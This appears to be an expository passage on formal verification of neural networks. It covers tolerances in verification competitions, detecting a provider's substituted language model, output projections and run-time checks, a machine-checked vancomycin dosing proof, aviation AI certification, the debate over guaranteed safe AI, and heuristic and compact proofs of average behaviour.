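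Gao and colleagues argue that little is lost in practice, since a system can hardly count as safe if a tiny perturbation would make it unsafe. This is convincing for a limit such as a minimum distance between cars, where a designer can add a few centimetres, but it doesn't work for requirements that inherently have no slack.

### Equations

In the power-grid benchmark described earlier, the power entering each junction should equal the power leaving it. The argument that this can't be verified exactly is short:

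1. The requirement is an equation that must hold at every input.
2. A trained network only approximates the solution, so it misses by some amount at most inputs.
3. A miss of any size breaks the equation.

The requirement is therefore false for almost every trained network, and a verifier that reports this tells the engineer nothing useful.

δ-decisions don't help here. The equation t = 0 is the same as −|t| ≥ 0, and −|t| is never above 0. An equation therefore has no slack even when it is exactly true, and a near-violation is a correct report at every δ.

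The benchmark therefore accepts an imbalance of up to some tolerance τ. Suppose τ is 0.1 megawatts and the solver works with δ = 0.001. If the worst imbalance is at most 0.099, the solver must prove the requirement, and if it is above 0.1, the solver must report a near-violation. The result is uncertain only between these values. The solver's δ can be set as small as running time allows, but τ has to come from someone who knows how much imbalance the grid can tolerate.

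A tolerance for each step can also be misleading when a network's predictions feed back into its inputs. If the predicted energy grows by 0.1% per step, the model is accurate at every step, but after 1,000 steps the energy is 2.7 times its original value.

### Counterexamples that worked on only one machine

The organisers of the annual competition faced the same problem when deciding which counterexamples to accept. Wu (2025) explained in a message to participants, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, that some inputs broke a requirement on one machine but not on another. The organisers attributed this to rounding and published two sets of results. One accepted a counterexample only if it broke the requirement when rerun, and the other also accepted those that came within 0.000001 of doing so.

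In the main track, Kaulen and colleagues counted 62 wrong answers without that tiny tolerance and 495 with it. All 433 additional wrong answers were reports that a property holds. SobolBox, which samples inputs instead of proving anything, gave 382 of them, so many of those 382 may have been mistaken. The other 51 came from four tools that compute bounds. They could be correct proofs of properties with almost no slack, but the scores don't distinguish these from mistakes. The only change in the ranking was that fifth and sixth place swapped.

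In the running example, a tolerance can make a true property look false. The requirement y ≤ 2 holds on the square, but if a judge lets inputs exceed their limits by 0.0001, then x1 = 1.0001 gives y = 2.0002. A tolerance on the output has a similar effect, because the output at (1, 0) is 2 and any tolerance would let that count as a violation.

The 2026 rules described earlier reject a counterexample like the first. A counterexample like the second earns full points but doesn't count against another tool's proof. This resembles a δ-decision because two opposite answers can both be acceptable when the slack is tiny.

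The organisers also specified the exact version of the software that computes the output, and ran it on a CPU rather than a GPU. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but doesn't settle what a valid counterexample is, because the reference software rounds too. Manino and colleagues reran known counterexamples in C, but they had no similar test for reports that a property holds, so they had to trust those reports.

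### Checking which model a provider ran

A provider that runs a large language model for paying customers could save money by secretly using a smaller or more heavily quantised model. Rerunning a request and comparing the text doesn't settle whether this happened, because honest runs can also differ through rounding. *IMMACULATE* (2026) explains that a small numerical error can change one token, and everything after it may then be different.

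*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares the provider's tokens with those that a trusted copy of the model predicts using the same random seed. Sharing the seed removes most legitimate variation. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly. *IMMACULATE* measures how far a run deviates from an ideal one in full precision, on the grounds that rounding errors form a stable pattern and a substituted model produces larger deviations. *TAO* (2025) sets an acceptable error for each operation in the network and traces a dispute to a single operation, which takes little compute to check. All three methods accept some deviation, so they could miss a provider's changes if the effects are small enough.

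### Building the requirement into the output

Designers can add a final step, called a projection, that replaces each output with the nearest acceptable one, instead of proving that the trained network meets the requirement. In the running example, where the requirement is y ≤ 2, this step returns the smaller of y and 2. The requirement then holds with no tolerance, even if the weights drift by 1% and the original output rises to 2.06. It also holds under rounding, because choosing the smaller of two stored numbers involves no arithmetic.

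An equation takes slightly more work to enforce. Suppose two generators must together supply exactly 100 megawatts and the network proposes 60 and 39.98. The projection splits the missing 0.02 equally, giving 60.01 and 39.99. If the first generator can't exceed 60, the nearest acceptable output is 60 and 40. With many such limits, the computer has to solve a small optimisation problem for every output, which can take longer than running the network.

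Rounding can still violate the equation. A computer that keeps three significant digits and divides 100 equally among three generators gives each 33.3, for a total of 99.9. Nonlinear equations, such as those for alternating current, usually have no formula for the nearest solution. The computer must search for it step by step and stop when the remaining error is small enough, so a tolerance is needed again.

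If the set of acceptable outputs is convex and fixed, projecting outputs onto it never moves two of them further apart in the L2 norm, so the network's Lipschitz constant in that norm remains valid. Projecting onto other sets can make the output jump. Suppose a car must avoid a tree by steering at least 1 degree left or right. The projection turns a proposal of 0.01 degrees left into 1 degree left, and 0.01 degrees right into 1 degree right. By the argument about classifiers, a continuous controller on a connected input region cannot steer left for some inputs and right for others without sometimes steering at the tree.

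A controller's acceptable outputs usually depend on its current state. The previous section began with a controller that did nothing when the deviation x was negative, so errors grew without limit:

x(k+1) = 1.1·x(k) − 0.1·u + e

Here u is the controller's output and e is an error of at most 0.01. To keep the deviation within 0.1, u must be between 11·x − 0.9 and 11·x + 0.9. At x = −0.1, the controller's output of 0 is too high, so the projection replaces it with −0.2. The next deviation is then between −0.1 and −0.08. The projection keeps this faulty controller safe without retraining, but where it intervenes, the output changes 11 times as fast as the deviation. The projection also relies on the model of the machine. If the deviation really grew by 12% per step instead of 10%, it could reach −0.102.

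A projection cannot enforce a requirement such as "the label must be correct", because nobody can write down the set of acceptable outputs. It also cannot enforce monotonicity or robustness, because these compare two runs and the projection receives only one output at a time. Designers have to build these properties into the whole network, as they do with 1-Lipschitz layers. A projection can also hide a fault by making a badly wrong output look acceptable.

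### Checking each output at run time

A system can also test each output as it appears and switch to a fallback if the test fails. The faulty controller could switch to u = 2·x whenever its own output puts 1.1·x − 0.1·u outside ±0.09. The fallback always passes the test when x is within ±0.1, so the deviation stays in that range. The rule keeps the network's output until x falls below about −0.082, where the output jumps from 0 to −0.164. The projection also starts changing the output at that point, but without a jump.

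The amount of computation required depends on the test. Leino and colleagues note that most methods for certifying robustness take several orders of magnitude longer than running the network, and that on moderately large image networks they time out after minutes or hours, or run out of memory. Such tests are too slow for a car that has to react immediately. The margin check in a GloRo network avoids this extra computation.

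Leino and colleagues also proved that using one constant for the whole input space needn't reduce the number of inputs that can be certified. For any finite set of inputs that a classifier can certify with local constants, another classifier gives the same answers and certifies them with a single global constant. Training may not find that classifier, however. Their network for handwritten digits was both correct and certified on 63% of test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, and it abstained or gave a wrong answer on the other 37%.

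A run-time check can't correct a wrong reading of x, because it uses the same reading as the network. Checking a single output also can't establish monotonicity, and it can establish long-term safety only if something like a barrier certificate turns that goal into a condition on the next step.

The fallback has to be safe in every state where the system might need it. Lamport's driver can always avoid a tree by slowing down as he gets closer and stopping if necessary, even if he then takes a long time to choose a side. Stopping doesn't help a driver who is already on a railway crossing, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all.

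## From a proved property to a safe system

A run-time check with an unsafe fallback doesn't protect anyone, even if the check itself is proved correct. Proofs about networks depend on facts outside the network in the same way. The argument from "the property is proved" to "the system is safe" runs as follows:

1. The network's output is acceptable for every input in a region.
2. If the output is acceptable, the harm we want to prevent can't happen.
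3. Every input that occurs in use lies in the region.
4. The model of the network's surroundings, such as the machine it controls, is right.
5. The system therefore won't cause the harm.

A verifier proves only the first line, and that proof may not cover the deployed network. Someone has to check the next three lines by other means.

### Harms that have no formula

Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a network that imitates human perception. To require that a network detect every pedestrian, we would need a formula that separates images of pedestrians from all other images, and with that formula we wouldn't need the network. A robustness requirement instead relies on a person's label for one photograph. If that label is wrong, a successful proof shows that the network is wrong throughout the region around that photograph.

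Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system. Their braking requirement mentions only speed and distance, which have precise definitions. The requirement also helps to rank mistakes, since a network that confuses a van with a lorry may still make the car brake in time. But it doesn't determine what the network should output for a particular image. They could use such requirements only to guide the search for counterexamples, not to derive a specification for the network.

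Harmful medical advice has no formula either. Ladner and colleagues describe how the designers of the safeNLP benchmark replaced one with examples:

1. They took sentences that were already sorted into two classes.
2. They reworded each sentence in one class by changing letters, words or the whole sentence.
3. They used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers.
4. They drew the smallest box around all versions of a sentence, and required a small network to put every point in that box in the same class.

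The box may exclude a new sentence with the same meaning and include one with a different meaning. Researchers call this mismatch the embedding gap. *NLP Verification* (2024) proposes using automatically generated rewordings to measure how well verified regions generalise. This can expose a poor region, but people or another program must still decide which sentences mean the same thing.

### How far a camera can move

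For cameras, it is hard to verify a region large enough to matter. The MetaRoom benchmark, whose networks recognise 20 kinds of indoor object, includes a camera shift of 0.01 millimetres, about a tenth of the thickness of a sheet of paper. Other queries in the benchmark turn the camera by angles such as 0.00025 degrees.

Proofs for many small regions could together cover a larger movement. Each proof covers a range of 0.00002 metres, so 5,000 proofs would cover 10 centimetres along one axis. But a camera can move along three axes and rotate around each. At the same spacing, covering 10 centimetres along each axis and one degree around each would take about 10²¹ proofs per scene.

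Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, verified much larger movements. When a camera views a flat surface, geometry gives an exact formula for the part of the original image that each pixel shows after the camera moves. They used it to bound each pixel's brightness:

1. Sample the brightness at several camera positions, and fit straight lines below and above the samples.
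2. Use a Lipschitz constant to calculate how far the brightness could cross those lines between samples.
3. Shift the lines by that amount, so that the bounds hold at every position.

The bounds for all pixels depend on the same camera position, so the region excludes many impossible images that a box would include.

One test used a network that predicts whether a runway is visible, which helps a pilot decide whether to continue a landing. The verifier certified 16% of the test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of one degree. The network had no robustness training, so a better one may exist. Networks from the annual competition also did poorly. For handwritten digits, the verifier certified 76% of images for a sideways turn of one degree, 25% for five degrees and none for ten. For the traffic-sign networks, it certified no images for any of the six movements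 tested, although 178 of those queries timed out.

These regions are closer to how a vehicle's camera images vary, but unless the camera only turns on the spot, the formula assumes a flat scene with nothing blocking the view. The regions also leave out fog, glare and dirt on the lens.

### A drug-dosing system with a machine-checked proof

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) connects a proof about a network to a proof about the system around it. The network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Every 12 hours, the network receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The goal is to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives.

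The model treats the body as a single volume V. A dose D produces this concentration after t hours:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ/(V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, and kₑ is the rate at which the body eliminates it. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The contributions of separate doses add up.

The network has to meet one condition: the current concentration plus the new dose's peak must not exceed the limit. The peak is proportional to the dose, so the condition is linear and a network verifier can check it. The safety of the whole treatment then follows by induction:

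1. Just before a dose, the concentration c is within the limit.
2. Doses are far enough apart that every earlier dose has passed its peak, so the earlier doses' combined contribution can only fall.
3. The new dose adds at most the limit minus c.
4. The concentration therefore stays within the limit until the next dose, when the argument starts again.

Like a barrier certificate, this induction turns a check of one step into a guarantee for all time. Sirman and colleagues wrote the specification once, in the language Vehicle. Vehicle translated it into queries for the verifier Marabou and a statement for the proof assistant Rocq, which checked the induction.

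When the concentration is exactly at the limit, the condition requires a dose of exactly zero. The network can't meet this requirement because its output is always slightly positive. Sirman and colleagues therefore check the condition only up to 99% of the limit. Above that, they require the output to be below a small threshold and count it as zero. A real device would also have to treat outputs below the threshold as zero.

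For example, suppose kₐ is 1 per hour and kₑ is 0.1 per hour. A dose then peaks after 2.6 hours at 77% of the concentration it would cause if all of it entered the blood at once. If the limit is 20 units and the patient is at 14, the dose may add at most 6 units at its peak.

Several assumptions remain, some of which Sirman and colleagues acknowledge. Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the proof. Sirman and colleagues also haven't evaluated the network as a treatment. The proved property rules out an overdose but not a dose too small to cure the infection, so a network that gave almost no drug could satisfy it.

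The model of the body is also questionable. It describes a drug taken by mouth, but the gut absorbs very little vancomycin, so hospitals treat severe infections of the blood and tissues by infusing it into a vein. The proof would need a different formula for an infusion. The constants can also change during treatment. If kidney damage reduced the elimination rate kₑ from 0.1 to 0.02 per hour, a first dose intended to peak at 20 units would peak at almost 24.

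The theorem itself allows for patients who start with some drug in their blood, but its formula for the total adds up only the doses given afterwards. In the example, 12 hours after the first dose, the true concentration could be 6.8 units while the formula gives 2.6. A device that calculated the concentration from its own record of doses could give a second dose that takes the patient above 22 units. A device that measured the concentration correctly would avoid this, and adding the initial drug to the formula would repair the theorem. Rocq can't detect such an omission because the proof of the theorem as written is correct.

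### What aviation authorities ask for

Aircraft certification must consider both the software and the system around it. According to Levy and Perl, the guideline ARP 4754 sets an acceptable failure probability for each function, such as one in a billion per hour for flight control. The software standard DO-178 then requires developers to trace their work to requirements. Levy and Perl report that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178.

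That record depends on what counts as a software failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, so a proof that it met them would not have prevented the crashes.

Learned components make requirements harder to write. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published a study on using formal methods for them. Its example was a network that estimates bearing life, like those in the collins_rul_cnn benchmark, for use in maintenance on the ground. The study found that formal methods could provide evidence of stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several certification objectives, and that the tools must be able to handle larger networks. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*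 describes a follow-up project that examined robustness, whether training data are representative and whether models generalise.

By late 2026, the main European documents were still proposals or drafts:

| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act | Proposed in November 2025 |
| AI Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Guidance that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Comments closed in August 2026 |
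| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing aeronautical systems with machine learning | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |

EASA intends the notice as a general framework, and it needs further rules for each area of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as moving towards such rules in September. The concept paper now covers operations in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

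The industry standard has been delayed. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, planned to publish it in June 2026. The later date in the table comes from EUROCAE's *WG-114*, which also lists supporting material due in June 2027. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

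A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a conference of aviation authorities lists questions to ask applicants. Many concern the links between a proof and the world:

- What is the system for, and what should nobody use it for?
- What are the limits of the conditions in which it will operate?
- Do the data represent those conditions, and does the evidence include abnormal and borderline cases?
- Can a person realistically notice a problem and take over?
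- How will the operator detect changes in the data or unexpected behaviour after deployment?

Robustness is one item among many, and the amount of evidence depends on the risk. This is reasonable, since a proof for small regions around test images doesn't resolve any of these questions. But "representative" and "realistic" are matters of judgement, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same system.

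### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to formalize the whole argument. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to that model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

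Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this can't give strong guarantees against the most serious threats:

1. A proof is about symbols, so its conclusion applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate.
2. Threats such as an engineered virus involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model in enough detail.
3. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can make.
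4. More capable AI won't remove these obstacles soon, because the missing part is knowledge of the world and not the ability to write proofs.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, answered such objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues, in part, that a useful world model can allow for uncertainty and doesn't have to predict everything exactly, and that people can start with limited applications.

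The drug example supports this reply. If a doctor doesn't know whether kₑ is 0.02 or 0.1 per hour, the proof can cover both values if the largest first dose is reduced by about 16%. This works because the model has only a few constants, and each has a known range. Nobody has a comparable list of everything that affects whether a piece of biological advice leads to an epidemic. A model that allowed every possibility would be accurate, but almost no action would be provably safe in it. Dickson's objection is therefore strong for open-ended threats, but much weaker for a pump or a power grid.

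### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, which mainly helps with the first line of the argument. Sirman and colleagues say that finding and proving the right property takes significant time, which limits the method's appeal to industry. If AI does most of that work, engineers can prove properties of more detailed models under wider ranges of conditions. For example, they could model the body as several compartments instead of a single volume, or let kₑ vary during treatment. AI can also help connect the tools, so that a proof assistant checks the verifier's result instead of accepting it as an axiom.

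EASA's paper for the conference proposes that AI tools may not need formal approval if their outputs are fully and independently verified. A proof accepted by a small trusted checker seems to meet this condition, although the paper doesn't discuss proofs.

AI can also suggest requirements and look for situations that a model omits. But a proof checker can't confirm that the resulting list is complete, or that a formula means what a doctor thinks it means. *Vancomycert* omits the initial drug, and using AI to prove the same theorem faster would not correct that. As proofs become easier to produce, people will need to compare more theorem statements with the real system.

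### Estimating average behaviour

Worst-case proofs also give looser bounds as networks grow. An alternative is to estimate how a network behaves on average, using its structure as well as samples. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed heuristic arguments as a basis for this in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. To make a heuristic argument, one assumes that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then revises the estimate.

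In the running example, suppose every point of the input square is equally likely. We can estimate the average output by treating x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 as normally distributed, each with the correct mean and spread. This gives 0.65, close to the true average of 0.67.

Rare events are harder to estimate. The two hidden units never both exceed 1, because their sum never exceeds 2. Each exceeds 1 on one eighth of the square, so if we treated them as independent, we would estimate that both exceed 1 on 1/64 of it, or about 1.6%.

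An overlooked connection between failures can also make an estimate far too low. If two sensors each fail on one flight in 1,000, assuming the failures are independent gives one double failure in a million flights. If ice blocks both sensors at once, the true rate could be close to one in 1,000.

Such estimates might reveal failures too rare for ordinary sampling to find. Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this on small transformers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Methods that extrapolated from the network's internal values did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which picks inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for that selection.

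Compact proofs also concern average behaviour, but they give a guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. Running a network on all 16.8 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 gives its exact accuracy. A shorter proof has to use an explanation of how the network works, for example that it attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies and found that, among proofs of the same length, better explanations gave tighter bounds.

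The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation didn't cover. These leftovers are small and have no visible pattern, but a proof must allow for the worst way they could combine. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 leftover errors of 0.01 each, with random signs. Their sum is typically about 0.1, but the worst case is 1. If every layer makes the bound ten times too large, it is 100,000 times too large after five layers.

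A heuristic argument would use the typical size instead, so its estimate would stay close to the network's usual behaviour. That is reasonable for random noise, but an attacker can choose an input that makes many small errors point the same way, which is how adversarial examples work.
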